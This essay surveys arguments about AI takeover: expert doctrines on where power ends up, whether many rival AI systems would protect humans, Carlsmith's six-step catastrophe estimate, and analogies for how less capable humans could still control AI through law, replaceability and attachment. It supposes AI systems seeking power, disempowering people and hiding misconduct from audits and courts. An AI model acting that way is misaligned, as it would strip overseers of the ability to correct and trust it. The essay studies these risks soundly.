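*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides experts by where they expect power to end up. Those who expect dominance think that whoever first builds a superintelligence will use it to speed up AI research, extend their lead and develop weapons that can disarm rivals cheaply. Those who expect extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will progress, but think the developers will lose control of the system. Those who expect replacement think AI will take over many human jobs without giving anyone such an overwhelming advantage. Two people can therefore agree that a superintelligence would defeat every rival and still disagree about whether it or its owners would be in charge.

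Many AI systems of similar ability might hold each other back, as rival countries sometimes do, but this wouldn't necessarily protect humans. Humans have never had a single world ruler, yet their divisions have done little to protect gorillas, and wars in the eastern Congo have made protecting them harder. We would be safer among many AI systems only if enough of them were on our side, or if they needed our help against each other.

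Having many systems also helps less if they share faults. Suppose each of ten systems has a 10% chance of turning against people. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten do so is one in ten billion. If they are copies of one model with one hidden fault, it is one in ten. Systems from different companies would probably fall in between, because developers use similar data and methods.

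AI systems could also be dangerous without one of them defeating all the others. In Carlsmith's version of the argument, many systems could seek power separately and together disempower nearly everyone. Grace thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking the AI systems can do in total, and how much of it serves their own goals. They probably couldn't take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

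People with AI tools might be able to keep up with independent AI systems, but Grace thinks an independent system would still have some advantages over a person with equally good tools. It would have the final goal available at every stage of the work, and it could use its own abilities more smoothly than a person uses a calculator. That smoothness matters for quick, frequent decisions, but much less for a large scientific project, where a delay of a few minutes makes almost no difference.

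One of her readers replied that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together will beat an AI and a person. This seems right if all that matters is how well the pair performs. But the person may be there to make sure the work serves human ends, which can be worth some loss of speed. If an AI makes a decision in one second and a person needs ten minutes to approve it, the pair takes about 600 times as long as the AI alone. That delay would hardly matter when planning a power station, but it could be disastrous during a cyberattack.

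### When the less capable are in charge

Greater capability doesn't always bring control, since less capable people often direct more capable ones. A baby can't feed itself or say what is wrong, but it can get its parents out of bed at night because they love it. Parents evolved this affection because those who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. An AI has no such history with us, so developers would have to create a similar attachment through training. That attachment would also have to last longer, since children grow up and can look after themselves, but we might depend on the AI permanently.

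Being loved also doesn't put a baby in control. Its parents decide where it lives and whether it gets vaccinated, even when it objects. If they are cruel, relatives or social workers can step in, because other adults are as capable as the parents. If a superintelligence treated us badly, there might be nobody equally capable to rescue us.

Voters direct people who know much more than they do. Most voters couldn't run a central bank or design a vaccination programme, but they can remove the government that appoints the people who do. This works because experts live under the same laws as everyone else, and because officials, judges and soldiers accept election results. Experts also disagree in public, which helps voters catch their mistakes. When soldiers stop accepting election results, as in a military coup, outnumbering the soldiers may not help voters.

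The same arrangement could work for AI while people still run the courts, the police and the army. A law can constrain an AI system only if someone can enforce it, by cutting off the system's power or seizing the computers it runs on. If AI systems also took over most of the work of enforcement, we would rely on them to enforce the law against each other. We would also need to understand enough of what they were doing to notice when they broke the law.

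The owner of a construction company can tell her engineers what to build even if she knows nothing about engineering, mainly because she can replace them. If one refuses, another will take the job, and the courts will uphold her ownership of the company. She also pays them, so they have a reason to want the company to succeed. Even so, managers sometimes enrich themselves at the owners' expense, because owners can't easily judge work they don't understand.

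A company can replace an AI model more easily than an engineer, as long as a rival model can do the same work without the same faults. The switch can take an afternoon. The company would have much less choice if only one system could run its factories, or if that system also controlled its bank accounts and backups. Pay might not motivate an AI at all, because it may not want anything its owner can give it.

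Voters and experts are all adult humans, as are owners and engineers, so the intelligence gaps between them are small compared with the gap between humans and gorillas. The gap between babies and their parents is very large, and a baby can't invoke the law or replace its parents, so it depends on their goals. This suggests that the law and the ability to replace it could keep a slightly superhuman AI in check, but that with a vastly superhuman AI we would depend mostly on whether it cared about us.

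### How a larger gap would change the other factors

Premise 4 of the gorilla argument is that whoever has the advantage in power decides the outcome. If the advantage in premise 3 is measured only by capability, premise 4 is true only if the machine also acts on goals that conflict with ours, its makers have failed to prevent this, and it can get resources and overcome anyone who opposes it.

In Carlsmith's 2021 report, an existential catastrophe also depends on several things going wrong. His argument has six steps, starting with people becoming able to build powerful planning systems and ending with those systems causing the catastrophe by permanently disempowering nearly everyone. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and estimated about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. The combined probability can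 be low even when each step is likely. If each of the six has a 60% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all six happen is less than 5%.

But a larger gap would make several of the later steps more likely at once. If an AI is slightly more capable than its owners and they suspect it of cheating, they can audit its work, take its developer to court or switch to a competitor. A far more capable AI might hide what it had done, persuade the court that nothing was wrong, and be the only system that could do the job. Its goals would then matter more, because little else would restrain it.

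How quickly the gap opens also matters. Grace describes a future in which AI does a small but growing share of the world's thinking for several decades, and people get a lot of practice dealing with its attempts to gain power. They could use that time to improve laws, training methods and ways of checking what AI systems do. But they would be practising on systems they could still defeat, and their methods might not work on much more capable ones.
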